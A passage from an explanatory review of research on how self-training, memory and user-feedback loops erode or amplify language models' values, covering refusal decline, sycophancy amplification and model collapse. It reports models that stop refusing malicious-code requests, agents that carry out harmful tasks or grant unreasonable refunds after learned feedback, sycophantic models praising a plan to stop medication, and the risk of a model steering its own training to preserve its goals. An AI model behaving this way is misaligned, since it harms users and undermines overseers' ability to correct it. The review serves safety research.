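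Pope and his colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model able to steer its own training could use that ability to preserve whatever goals it currently has, good or bad.

### What self-training did to refusals

The third premise has the best evidence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the safety of models before and after other teams trained them on self-generated tasks. Four of the models were trained with Absolute Zero, a method that uses no outside data. A model invents coding tasks and tries to solve them. It earns a reward for correct solutions, which a Python program checks, and for inventing tasks at a level it can learn from.

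The table shows percentages before and after training. The first three columns give the share of safe answers to harmful requests, and the last gives the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not reported |
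| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of four or five points there is weak evidence by itself. But all 14 scores fell, and SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, enough to rule out chance in the choice of questions. The most striking drop was in refusals of malicious code, where the smaller Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

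Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually over the whole run, so the decline did not come from a single bad update.

An agent that operates a computer showed a similar decline after training on a curriculum built around its own failures. In 140 risky situations, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it did so. The agent had also become much better at computer tasks in general, and its success rate in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Greater skill may explain some of the increase in unsafe completions, but it can't explain why the agent stopped refusing.

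Two of the models in the table began as base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training as assistants, so they had little intended behaviour to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) avoid this problem in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* by starting from three small chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero, and separately with EVOL-RL, which improves mathematical reasoning through problems the model generates, and then tested the models on 520 harmful requests. Under EVOL-RL, refusals fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3 4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma 2 2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. Results with Absolute Zero were similar.

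The models' refusal rates fell 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and had levelled off at about 70–75% by the end. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to lower them further, but the levelling-off doesn't support that. It looks more like a loop with k below 1, where the error settles at e / (1 − k). If k is 0.8 and each round adds five points of error, the total stops growing at 25 points. There may be a simpler explanation, such as a core set of refusals that this training doesn't affect. Either way, a model can stop drifting and still comply with more than a quarter of harmful requests.

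### Harmless data can do the damage

The drift did not require harmful training examples. Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and solutions that one Absolute Zero model had generated and found only ordinary coding material. They then trained the original model on the correct solutions, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. The share of its HarmBench answers that were safe fell from 70.5% to 52.3% after SFT, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning.

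The researchers suspect that pressure to perform well on tasks overwrites safety training, which earlier research had found to be shallow. A single comparison on one model can't establish that, and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts. Whatever the cause, a classifier that screened the training data for attacks or harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Many user-feedback loops would also rely on supervised fine-tuning, the more damaging of the two methods in this comparison.

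Agents that learn through memory show a similar effect without any change to their weights. They keep notes on past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless web and household tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose for every model on all three tests. On the web browsing test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

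When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Giving the agents more notes at a time made them less safe. To check whether longer prompts alone were responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 51% with notes added as it worked and 37% with neither notes nor extra instructions.

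In a review of the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, most of the notes responsible described how to get things done and gave no guidance on when to stop. In other cases, the notes had merely helped the agent produce output in the right format, so a task that used to fail now succeeded. Such cases made up 18% to 39% of the changes on the household test, depending on the model, so part of the apparent loss of safety there was a gain in competence.

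Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a much larger model that initially refused nearly all requests for malicious code. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, worked through 50 programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its success on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. With the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

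### When a user rewards the wrong thing

One of Shao and colleagues' memory experiments comes closer to a loop driven by user feedback. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and remembered how they rated it. Its behaviour on test questions was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and came to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety score had collapsed. This was a single scenario with ten test questions at a time, but it suggests that drift can be sudden, so a few good test results in a row may be poor evidence about the next round.

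They also wrote 40 cases in which the agent's records showed that bad conduct had earned good results. In one, a medical agent's records favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Claude Sonnet 4, given similar records, told a patient shot in the chest to call an ambulance. In one run, unsafe responses ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model gave an unsafe response without the records.

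These histories were deliberately misleading, so the figures don't indicate how often real feedback would cause such failures. The models could still answer well, and deleting the memory would restore their behaviour. In a self-training loop, the lesson would be in the weights, so the developers would need a saved copy of an earlier model to undo it.

### What it took to reverse the decline

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers from an existing dataset. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. It regained 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost, though differences this small could be due to chance. They note that the repair requires outside data and human supervision, which makes the system less autonomous, but pessimists would say the system needs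 both.

When the memory agents were told to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, the coding model's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss in its success on programming problems. In the misleading cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Zhao and colleagues instead let agents remember having refused harmful tasks. This largely stopped the rise in attacks, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks.

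The most successful remedy is the one that Liu and colleagues developed, which holds part of the model's internal activity close to its starting state. They use a transcoder, an additional network that translates the activity of a model's layer into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, they calculate how much it contributes to a refusal:

contribution = (change in log P(refusal) per unit of the feature) × (activity of the feature)

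They average this over harmful prompts and keep the features that score above a threshold on three different sets of prompts. The result, which they call the safety circuit, contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features. During self-training, they subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = task reward − λ × (distance of these features from their starting activity)

In one version of the calculation, the distance for each penalized feature is proportional to the square of its change, so large changes add much more to the penalty than small ones. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the other features can change freely.

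With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. A separate reward model that penalised unsafe answers preserved refusals less well and reduced the task gains. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty also worked in a model with 9 billion parameters and in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

Switching off the features cut Llama's refusal rate on new harmful requests from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The features are clearly important, but the model still refused nearly half the requests without them, so they can't be the whole mechanism. The paper also gives λ for this experiment as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. Its own chart shows refusals of only about 90% at 0.5, which makes 0.8 more plausible. At 0.8, the paper reports that the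 share of harmless requests wrongly refused is "below 18%". If the true figure is close to that, it would be a serious drawback for a health assistant.

The anchor is an external check that also resists good changes, like a DPO reference model that is never updated. It protects only behaviour that someone has identified in advance, so protecting the kidney warning would require finding the features behind good warnings.

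### What a model that tried might do

Optimists can reply that none of these experiments tested their forecast. The self-training loops taught coding, mathematics, planning or computer use, and the memory agents took notes on how to finish tasks. Nobody asked a model to write training data about its values, or told it that training might weaken them. The results show that refusals erode when a loop does nothing to maintain them, but a model that was trying to preserve its values might do much better.

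This is a fair reply, and some evidence makes it more plausible. Open Character Training found that a model's character was more stable when the model had trained on texts about that character. Pope and his colleagues cite work in which mixing 1% of old data into new training preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. So a few well-chosen examples in each round might be enough to prevent the erosion.

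Someone or something has to choose the corrective examples. If developers select them once and freeze them, they have added the kind of outside check that pessimists call for. If the model selects or rewrites them every round, its errors can affect the examples meant to correct it. Pope and his colleagues warn of this problem in systems that choose which old data to keep, since each choice influences later ones and a bias can grow. Training on user feedback may also neglect the model's values by default, because people mostly bring an assistant tasks and rarely ask it to reflect on its values.

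An experiment could test which of the two forecasts is right. Researchers would take a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests and run the same loop three times: with tasks alone, with tasks and a fixed set of the developers' examples, and with tasks and new examples that the model writes each round to maintain its good behavior. If the model kept refusing harmful requests as reliably in the third run as in the second over many rounds, that would be evidence against the fourth premise.

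## What decides whether a trait grows, holds or fades

On one view, whether a trait grows, holds or fades depends less on what the model is like at the start than on the selector, meaning whoever or whatever decides which answers become training data, and on how the training step uses those answers. The same health assistant could become more careful in one training loop and careless in another. Optimists instead expect a good model's training data to keep it good, while pessimists expect training after release to erode its good behaviour. Two groups of experiments followed traits round by round, and together they cover loops with and without a selector.

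### Copying without a selector

Roe and colleagues studied models that train on their own answers, with nobody selecting among them. They gave each model one of seven traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing manner), luck (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA stock, and misalignment (here, reckless advice, much of it about money).

The researchers made a seed model by fine-tuning an original model on a small set of examples showing the trait. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. The researchers used SFT to train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers (a restarted update), and that copy wrote the answers for the next round. In another version, base models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, which imitates how model-written text on the web ends up in later models' training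 data.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in any round from the fourth onwards, the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's. The threshold screens out most of the scoring noise. But a temporary rise in a single round is enough to count as amplification, and a run whose seed model scores above 85 can never qualify.

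Amplification was rare. It occurred in 12 of the 270 document runs, and in the SFT runs it depended on tiny differences in the amount of data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters became steadily more superstitious when it started from 24 seed examples and trained on 30 or 40 answers a round. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth round. With more data, traits mostly held steady. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds. This is why the paper's title calls the process "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it mostly changes nothing further.

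The researchers then repeated the SFT settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random numbers used to sample the model's answers and train it. With the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in one of 170 runs.

That last figure probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is. In one hopelessness setting, the seed model barely showed the trait with 14 seed examples but showed it clearly with 16. Because the margin was so narrow, a retrained seed model often had no hopelessness to amplify. The runs that kept the seed model are the better test, and in those runs most traits rarely or never grew again.

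### What a selector adds

A separate experiment added a judge to the loop. The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it judged best. The researcher then trained the model on those two with supervised fine-tuning and measured the trait again on held-out prompts.

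Two quantities, both measurable before any training, determine roughly how far the trait moves. The spread is the standard deviation of the trait scores among the six candidates, which is a measure of how much they differ. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. It runs from −1, where the judge always prefers answers with less of the trait, to 1, where it always prefers answers with more. The rule is

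change in the trait ≈ spread × agreement

The rule follows from two assumptions. One is that after SFT, the model's average trait score matches the average of the answers the judge kept. The other is that trait scores rise in a straight line with the judge's ratings. An answer that the judge rates one standard deviation above average then has a trait score higher than average by spread × agreement. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best two of six are on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. So the full formula is

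change ≈ 0.95 × spread × agreement

and 0.95 is close enough to 1 to leave out. A different selector would need a different factor. It would be about 1.27 for a judge that kept only the best of six, and about 0.70 for one that kept three. Animal breeders use an equation of the same form to predict how much a herd will change when they choose which animals reproduce.

Suppose we score the health assistant's answers from 0, for no warning, to 1, for a full one. The average is 0.50, the spread is 0.20, and the judge's agreement with warnings is 0.5. The change is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the next model should average about 0.60. If the judge marks answers down for warnings and its agreement is −0.5, the next model should average 0.40. If the judge scores only grammar, and grammar is unrelated to warnings, the agreement is zero and the average should stay at 0.50. It should also stay there if all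 six answers contain the same warning, however heavily the judge penalizes it, because every answer the judge could pick has that warning.

Theorists have derived close relatives of this rule. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, started from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in public datasets. If r is how much users like a picture and K is the number on offer, they prove that

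average of eʳ next round ≥ average now + ((K − 1) / K) × variance of eʳ / maximum of eʳ

Here the trait is whatever users like, so selection favors it by definition. The guaranteed gain depends on the variance (the square of the spread) in how much users like the pictures, because users choose almost at random when pictures are nearly equally good. By contrast, a judge that always keeps its top two pictures selects just as strictly when the differences are small.

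Ferbach and colleagues also show that the variance in such a loop eventually shrinks to zero, leaving the model producing only the best-liked outputs that it could already produce at the start. With a very large number of candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with the penalty strength β set to 1/t. Ten rounds of users picking favourites would therefore match one round at β = 0.1, even though no one specified a reward. The proofs assume that each model learns its training data perfectly, which real models don't.

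*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same quantity to analyse when training on a reward learned from human preferences makes a model more likely to go along with what the user believes. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the model before this training, between going along with the user and earning reward. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the spreads of the two variables. To a first approximation, sycophancy rises if answers that go along with the user earn more reward on average than answers that don't. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on going along with the user that prevents the rise. In terms of the rule, this penalty removes the selector's agreement with sycophancy and changes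 its other preferences as little as possible.

### How well the rule predicts

In the gambling and insecure-code runs, both steps of the rule held up reasonably well. Over 367 rounds, spread × agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set of candidates. Over 340 rounds, the average of the kept answers predicted the model's next score with a mean error of 0.081 on a 0-to-1 scale. Assuming no change gave a mean error of 0.128, so the rule was only moderately better for a single round.

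The prediction method did much better over whole runs. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher predicted each run's final score with a mean error of 0.118, against 0.431 for assuming no change. The runs had moved 0.31 on average after one round and 0.43 after four, so most of the movement came early, as expected if selection uses up the variety it works on. A developer who waited several rounds before testing could therefore miss most of the change while it was happening.

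The researcher then simulated the runs with random noise added at each step. The resulting ranges were meant to contain 80% of the real final scores but contained 89%, which suggests they were a little too wide. The size of the noise came from errors measured in the same experiment, so this is a weaker test than forecasting new runs would have been.

Deliberately changing the two quantities also had the expected effect, though the researcher tried each change only once. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original base model restored the spread, and the trait began to move again in the direction the judge preferred. In another run, a model's preference for risk had risen almost to the top of the scale under the judge. The researcher then replaced the judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answers, which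 set agreement to −1, and the preference fell. This reversal, in a single run, is the most direct support for the third view.

### When the selector changes too

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. Agreement depends on both the judge and the answers it sees. A judge that likes confident writing will favour risky answers as long as they are the more confident ones. If training makes the cautious answers confident too, the same judge may stop favouring risk. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, such changes made the trait grow in some models and fade in others. First-round measurements couldn't have distinguished these runs.

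With human users, agreement could also change because their tastes change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends Ferbach's mathematics to this case. Users again pick favourites and the next model trains on the picks, but after every round users' tastes move a little towards what the model now produces. If the model trains only on the picks, any possible output can end up as the only one it produces. An output eventually does so if, at the start, the model produces it often enough and users like it enough.

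The same could happen with the health assistant. Patients who mostly get bare doses may come to expect them and find any warning odd, so agreement becomes more negative as warnings become rarer. That pushes k, the share of an error that survives a round, above 1. A selector with a fixed idea of the right amount of warning would favour more warning when the model gives too little and less when it gives too much, which keeps k below 1. So whether errors shrink depends partly on whether the selector's standard stays fixed.

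Wei and colleagues also prove that mixing enough fixed outside data into every round leads to the same outcome from any starting point. By their bound, with moderately choosy users (a sharpness setting of 1), one round of picking could magnify the difference between two models by a factor of up to 139, so the difference would be certain to shrink only if users' picks made up less than 1% of the training data. This is a worst case, and much less outside data may be enough in practice. Their experiments, on small images and on news text written by GPT-2, an early language model, support the general pattern but involve no real patients or chat users.

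### Always preferring the newer model

Roe and colleagues found that only one kind of loop reliably amplified traits, DPO with continual updates. After a first round on the seed examples, each preferred answer came from the latest model and each rejected answer from the original one. The latest model was also the reference for the DPO penalty. They tested this loop on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with four of the seven traits.

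| Training method | Weights at the start of each round | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original | Mostly held or faded; growth rare and fragile |
| SFT, hopelessness | Latest | Grew in some settings, much as with restarts |
| Documents | Original | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Latest | No growth found |
| DPO | Latest | Bliss and luck grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, misalignment barely |
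| DPO | Original | Mostly no growth; in one aggressive setting, a rise that stopped after the second round |

The latest model's answer was labelled as preferred in every DPO pair, without a person or model judging it. This simulates users who always prefer the newer version. Roe and colleagues study this case because companies update models using ratings and comparisons from users, who may consistently favour warmth, optimism or flattery, and whose tastes may shift towards the habits of the model they use.

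The assumption leaves out most of what users do. They usually see and react to one answer, with no older version to compare. They disagree with one another, they would sometimes prefer the older answer, and, as Roe and colleagues accept, they may turn against a trait once it becomes extreme. In the experiment, the newer answer won even after a model had become incoherent. The results therefore show what would happen if users always preferred the newer model, not how strongly real users favour any trait. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this kind of growth, but it was not among the four traits they ran with DPO.

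The selection rule explains part of this pattern, although this is inference, because Roe and colleagues never measured spread or agreement. Their SFT and document loops had no selector. Every answer went into the training data, so agreement was zero and, under the rule, traits should not change. This fits their finding that traits held steady when there was plenty of data. With little data, chance matters more. If individual answers typically fall about 30 points from the model's true average, the average of 30 answers will typically be off by five or six points, and the average of 1,000 by about one. Small batches could therefore push a trait up in one run and down in the next, as happened with the luck trait.

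Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs with the same seed models, so chance doesn't explain it. These models often got stuck repeating that they were sorry or had tried everything. Perhaps SFT on repetitive text makes them repeat themselves more, and the scoring model counts the repetition as despair, but nobody has tested this.

The rule alone doesn't explain the DPO results either. The preferred answers came from the latest model, so a model that only imitated them would not have changed. But DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. If the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the original, the training signal is the difference between them, and the updated model moves further in that direction. Roe and colleagues got the same growth in luck when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original. Any source of rejected answers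 with less of the trait should have the same effect.

The DPO formula shows how strong this push could be. If the answers differ only in whether they show the trait, a run that reached its optimum would give

new odds = starting odds × (odds in preferred answers / odds in rejected answers)^(1/β)

Suppose 10% of the original model's answers show the trait, 12% of the latest model's do, and β is 0.1. Training the latest model to the optimum would raise the rate to about 51%, and training the original model to the optimum would raise it to about 46%, so restarting from the original weights would hardly help.

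The restarted runs stayed flat, so they must have stopped far short of that. Most made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate. One such round was probably too short to rebuild the trait from scratch, while the continual runs could add each small step to the one before. If so, restarting protects a model only as long as each round is small. The one restarted setting that produced some growth fits this explanation, since it combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high throughout.

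### Growth at the cost of coherence

Traits that grew usually made the answers worse. By the end of one SFT run, the superstitious model scored close to the maximum for luck, and its answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. A misaligned model trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults. Under continual DPO, GPT-4o-mini still gave the blissful model good scores for coherence, but by the fourth round the model's sentences had shrunk to a few words each.

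Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a model that can only produce emojis is not much use, and users or developers would notice before the trait did much harm. The deterrent was weaker in their continual DPO runs. In the superstitious models, the number of plausible next words at each step rose along with the trait, as the models found more ways to express it. This number fell sharply only in three runs with weak penalties and large datasets, and the models in those runs also lost much of their coherence.

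The sycophantic models trained with SFT are more worrying because their answers became formulaic but stayed fluent as sycophancy grew. The coherence problem therefore gave no protection in the cases where it would have mattered most. When users asked about stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, these models called them brave and inspiring and never advised against the plan. Sycophancy grew in only a few settings, and the growth recurred in 5 of 40 repeats with the same seed models.

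A loop with users may also offer less protection against trait growth. Roe and colleagues' loops didn't filter out bad writing, so incoherent answers went straight into the next round's data. Users who get an incoherent answer, such as a string of clovers, will complain or leave, and the answer probably won't become a training example. But they may well say thanks for a fluent answer that leaves out a kidney warning. Selection by users could therefore remove the incoherence and leave the trait. No one has run this comparison, but it would be easy to add a coherence filter to a DPO loop and see whether traits grow further.

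### What the rule implies for a good model

The model's goodness still matters under the third view, because the values of a model that selects its own training data help determine the agreement. A health assistant that prefers its more careful answers would become more careful, which is roughly what the optimists predict. But it would have to keep recognising careful answers after several rounds of training, which the pessimists doubt. Both sides are making claims about what happens to agreement when the model is also the selector.

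Consistent behavior can also slow the loss of a good trait. Suppose users dislike kidney warnings, and the agreement between their feedback and the warnings is −0.5. If the assistant gives the warning in 90% of its answers, the average spread within a set of six is about 0.19, and the rule predicts a loss of about nine percentage points in the next round. If it gives the warning in 99% of its answers, every answer in most sets of six includes it, so the average spread is about 0.02 and the predicted loss is about one point.

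That protection weakens as warnings become rarer, because the answers vary more and users have more to select from. If agreement stays at −0.5, the share of answers with a warning falls from 99% to 98%, 96%, 91% and then 83% over four rounds, with each loss about twice the one before.

A model that rewrites its answers after complaints could lose the protection much sooner. In the selection experiment, the judge could only choose among candidates, and most of these were answers the model would have given anyway. When a patient calls a warning tedious and the assistant rewrites its answer without the warning, selection has a new version to favor, even if the model would almost never have written it unprompted.

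These calculations apply the rule well outside the conditions that produced it. The rule comes from short runs on two small models, using SFT on a few selected answers and testing only two traits. For insecure code, the experiment scored the models' descriptions of their coding habits, not the code they wrote. Roe and colleagues tested SFT on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their DPO loops used only the 4-billion-parameter model, and their seed examples were mostly extreme versions of each trait. Neither group of experiments included a real user.

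The rule also covers only traits that vary among the candidate answers. When Shao and colleagues trained a model on ordinary code that it had written, it refused fewer harmful requests, although none of the training examples involved a refusal. The spread in refusals was zero, so the rule would have predicted no change. Similarly, feedback from impatient users may not remove a kidney warning that an assistant always gives, but training the assistant to fix spreadsheets still could.

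## What model collapse does to values

A model that trains on its own answers can lose a behaviour even if no user or judge selects against it. Each round uses a limited number of answers, and a behaviour that happens to be missing from them is not reinforced. Over many rounds, the model loses rare content and variety first, then quality, a process researchers call model collapse.

### How chance removes rare behaviour

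Suppose the health assistant's answers vary in how cautious they are, and the variation follows a bell curve. Draw n answers, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n more answers from the new curve, and repeat. Any set of answers lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so each fit slightly understates the variance:

expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/n)

With 100 answers a round, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, and after 100 rounds about 37% of it is left.

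Statisticians can correct the understatement by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. Chance gains and losses multiply, so if the variance rises by half and then falls by half, only 75% of it is left. In most runs the variance shrinks, but in a few it grows enough to keep the average constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before the curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to n, so the collapse is slow when each round uses many answers.

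A rare behaviour can vanish much sooner. If a share p of the answers show it, the chance that none of n answers does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of its answers, there is a 37% chance that a training round of 100 answers contains no example of it. If the next model reproduces only what is in its training data, the behaviour is then gone for good. The chance of having lost it by the tenth round is about 84% with 100 answers a round, about 18% with 1,000, and practically zero with 10,000.

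Given enough rounds, a behaviour that starts at 1% disappears in 99% of runs and appears in every answer in the remaining 1%. Until then, its survival depends more on the number of examples than on the percentage. Suresh and colleagues prove that a behaviour with m examples in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k). A company that trains on a million conversations a round therefore needn't worry about losing a 1% behaviour by chance, but a behaviour that comes up once in a million conversations has a 37% risk of disappearing in the first round.

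The loss is much faster if the sampling is biased. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated a bell curve with 10,000 samples a round. At that sample size, chance alone would take thousands of rounds to reduce the variance much, but with a built-in sampling bias the variance collapsed rapidly.

### Which values are most exposed

Model collapse is very unlikely to remove politeness, because if 95% of answers are polite, a batch of 100 will practically always include some polite ones. A kidney warning for people who combine certain drugs, or advice to call for help in a crisis, is much more likely to be lost because few answers call for it. Many of the behaviours developers care about most are similarly rare, and a model could lose several of them while remaining pleasant in nearly every conversation.

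This is an inference from the mathematics, not from experiments on values, and it may not carry over fully. In the derivation, each model is trained from scratch, so it lacks whatever its data lacks. A language model that trains on 100 answers about sore throats, however, keeps most of what it already knew about kidneys. Users also supply the questions in a feedback loop, so questions from people with kidney disease will keep appearing. If the model writes the questions too, those questions may not keep appearing.

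A behaviour that drops out of the data probably doesn't vanish at once. But without examples to reinforce it, other training can gradually weaken it, as training on ordinary code weakened refusals.

The closest evidence on values comes from Roe and colleagues, who seeded traits in models and then trained the models on their own answers. The traits mostly held or faded. They were general manners and beliefs that could appear in answers to many ordinary questions, so the results don't show what happens to a behaviour that only one question in a thousand calls for.

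*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) predicts that collapse will erase data from marginalised communities first and strengthen dominant viewpoints. If so, a health assistant could keep the majority's idea of respectful care and lose the exceptions that some patients need.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They named three sources of error that can build up over rounds of training: too few samples, a model too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation for every passage and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations.

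Later generations of the model predicted real text less well. They increasingly wrote passages to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but they also produced some that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

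Part of the loss may come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so it leaves out unusual text even when the model could have produced it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies mostly threw away the old data each round. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to them. The models' error on held-out stories rose each round when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept.

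Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the researchers ran a third version with equally large collections of only new model-written stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The extra data therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit of keeping the original stories. Error also rose faster when the models wrote at a low temperature, which makes them favour their more probable words.

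The researchers explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every round adds fresh random noise. If the new data replace the old, the noise enters the next model at full strength and the errors add up. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much. The error is a square, so that batch adds only 1/i² as much to it. With c as the error after the first round,

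error with replacement = c × n

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where n is now the number of rounds. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however long the loop runs. The table gives the error as a multiple of c; the middle column is approximate.

| Rounds | New data replace old | New data replace old, but each batch is larger | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
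| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A model can lose rare features even when its average error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. One would expect the same pattern with values, with common ones surviving and minor ones disappearing, though this evidence comes from a single kind of image model.

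With accumulation, a warning in the health assistant's original examples would stay in the training data, but its share could still shrink. If one of 100 original answers had the warning and the next nine batches of 100 had none, the warning would appear in only one of 1,000 answers.

### What researchers still dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found eight definitions in the research, some of them conflicting, and argued that the threat had been oversimplified. *Context Collapse* (2026) spells out several of them. One defines collapse as error that grows without limit, another as variety that shrinks towards zero, and another as the disappearance of whole groups of real data from the model's output. Accumulation rules out unlimited error in the regression model, but the face generator without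 glasses arguably still meets the last definition, which is the one that matters for a rarely needed value.

*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because developers never throw out all their real data and train only on random outputs. This is a good objection to forecasts that model-written web pages will ruin future models, but it is weaker for a self-training loop, where a nightly update might well use only that day's examples. The starting weights preserve much of what the model learned from the old data, but nothing in the new data reinforces it.

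There is now little disagreement on the main practical point, which is to keep real data in the training set. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) still treats the loss of variance as inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data, and describes access to the original data as an anchor. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. It is less clear whether larger models and datasets help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which they made collapse worse.

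The original data need not be human writing in every round, either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any chain of training data leads to it from an unstable source, so a model can train entirely on synthetic data from a stable source without collapsing. By that reasoning, a frozen copy of the health assistant could supply the steady part of each round's data.

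### Changes inside the model

Most of this research measures what models write. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens inside them. They continually updated Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B over five rounds, training each model only on text from the previous round. A control model received the same amount of training on fresh human text, to separate the effect of model-written data from that of training in general.

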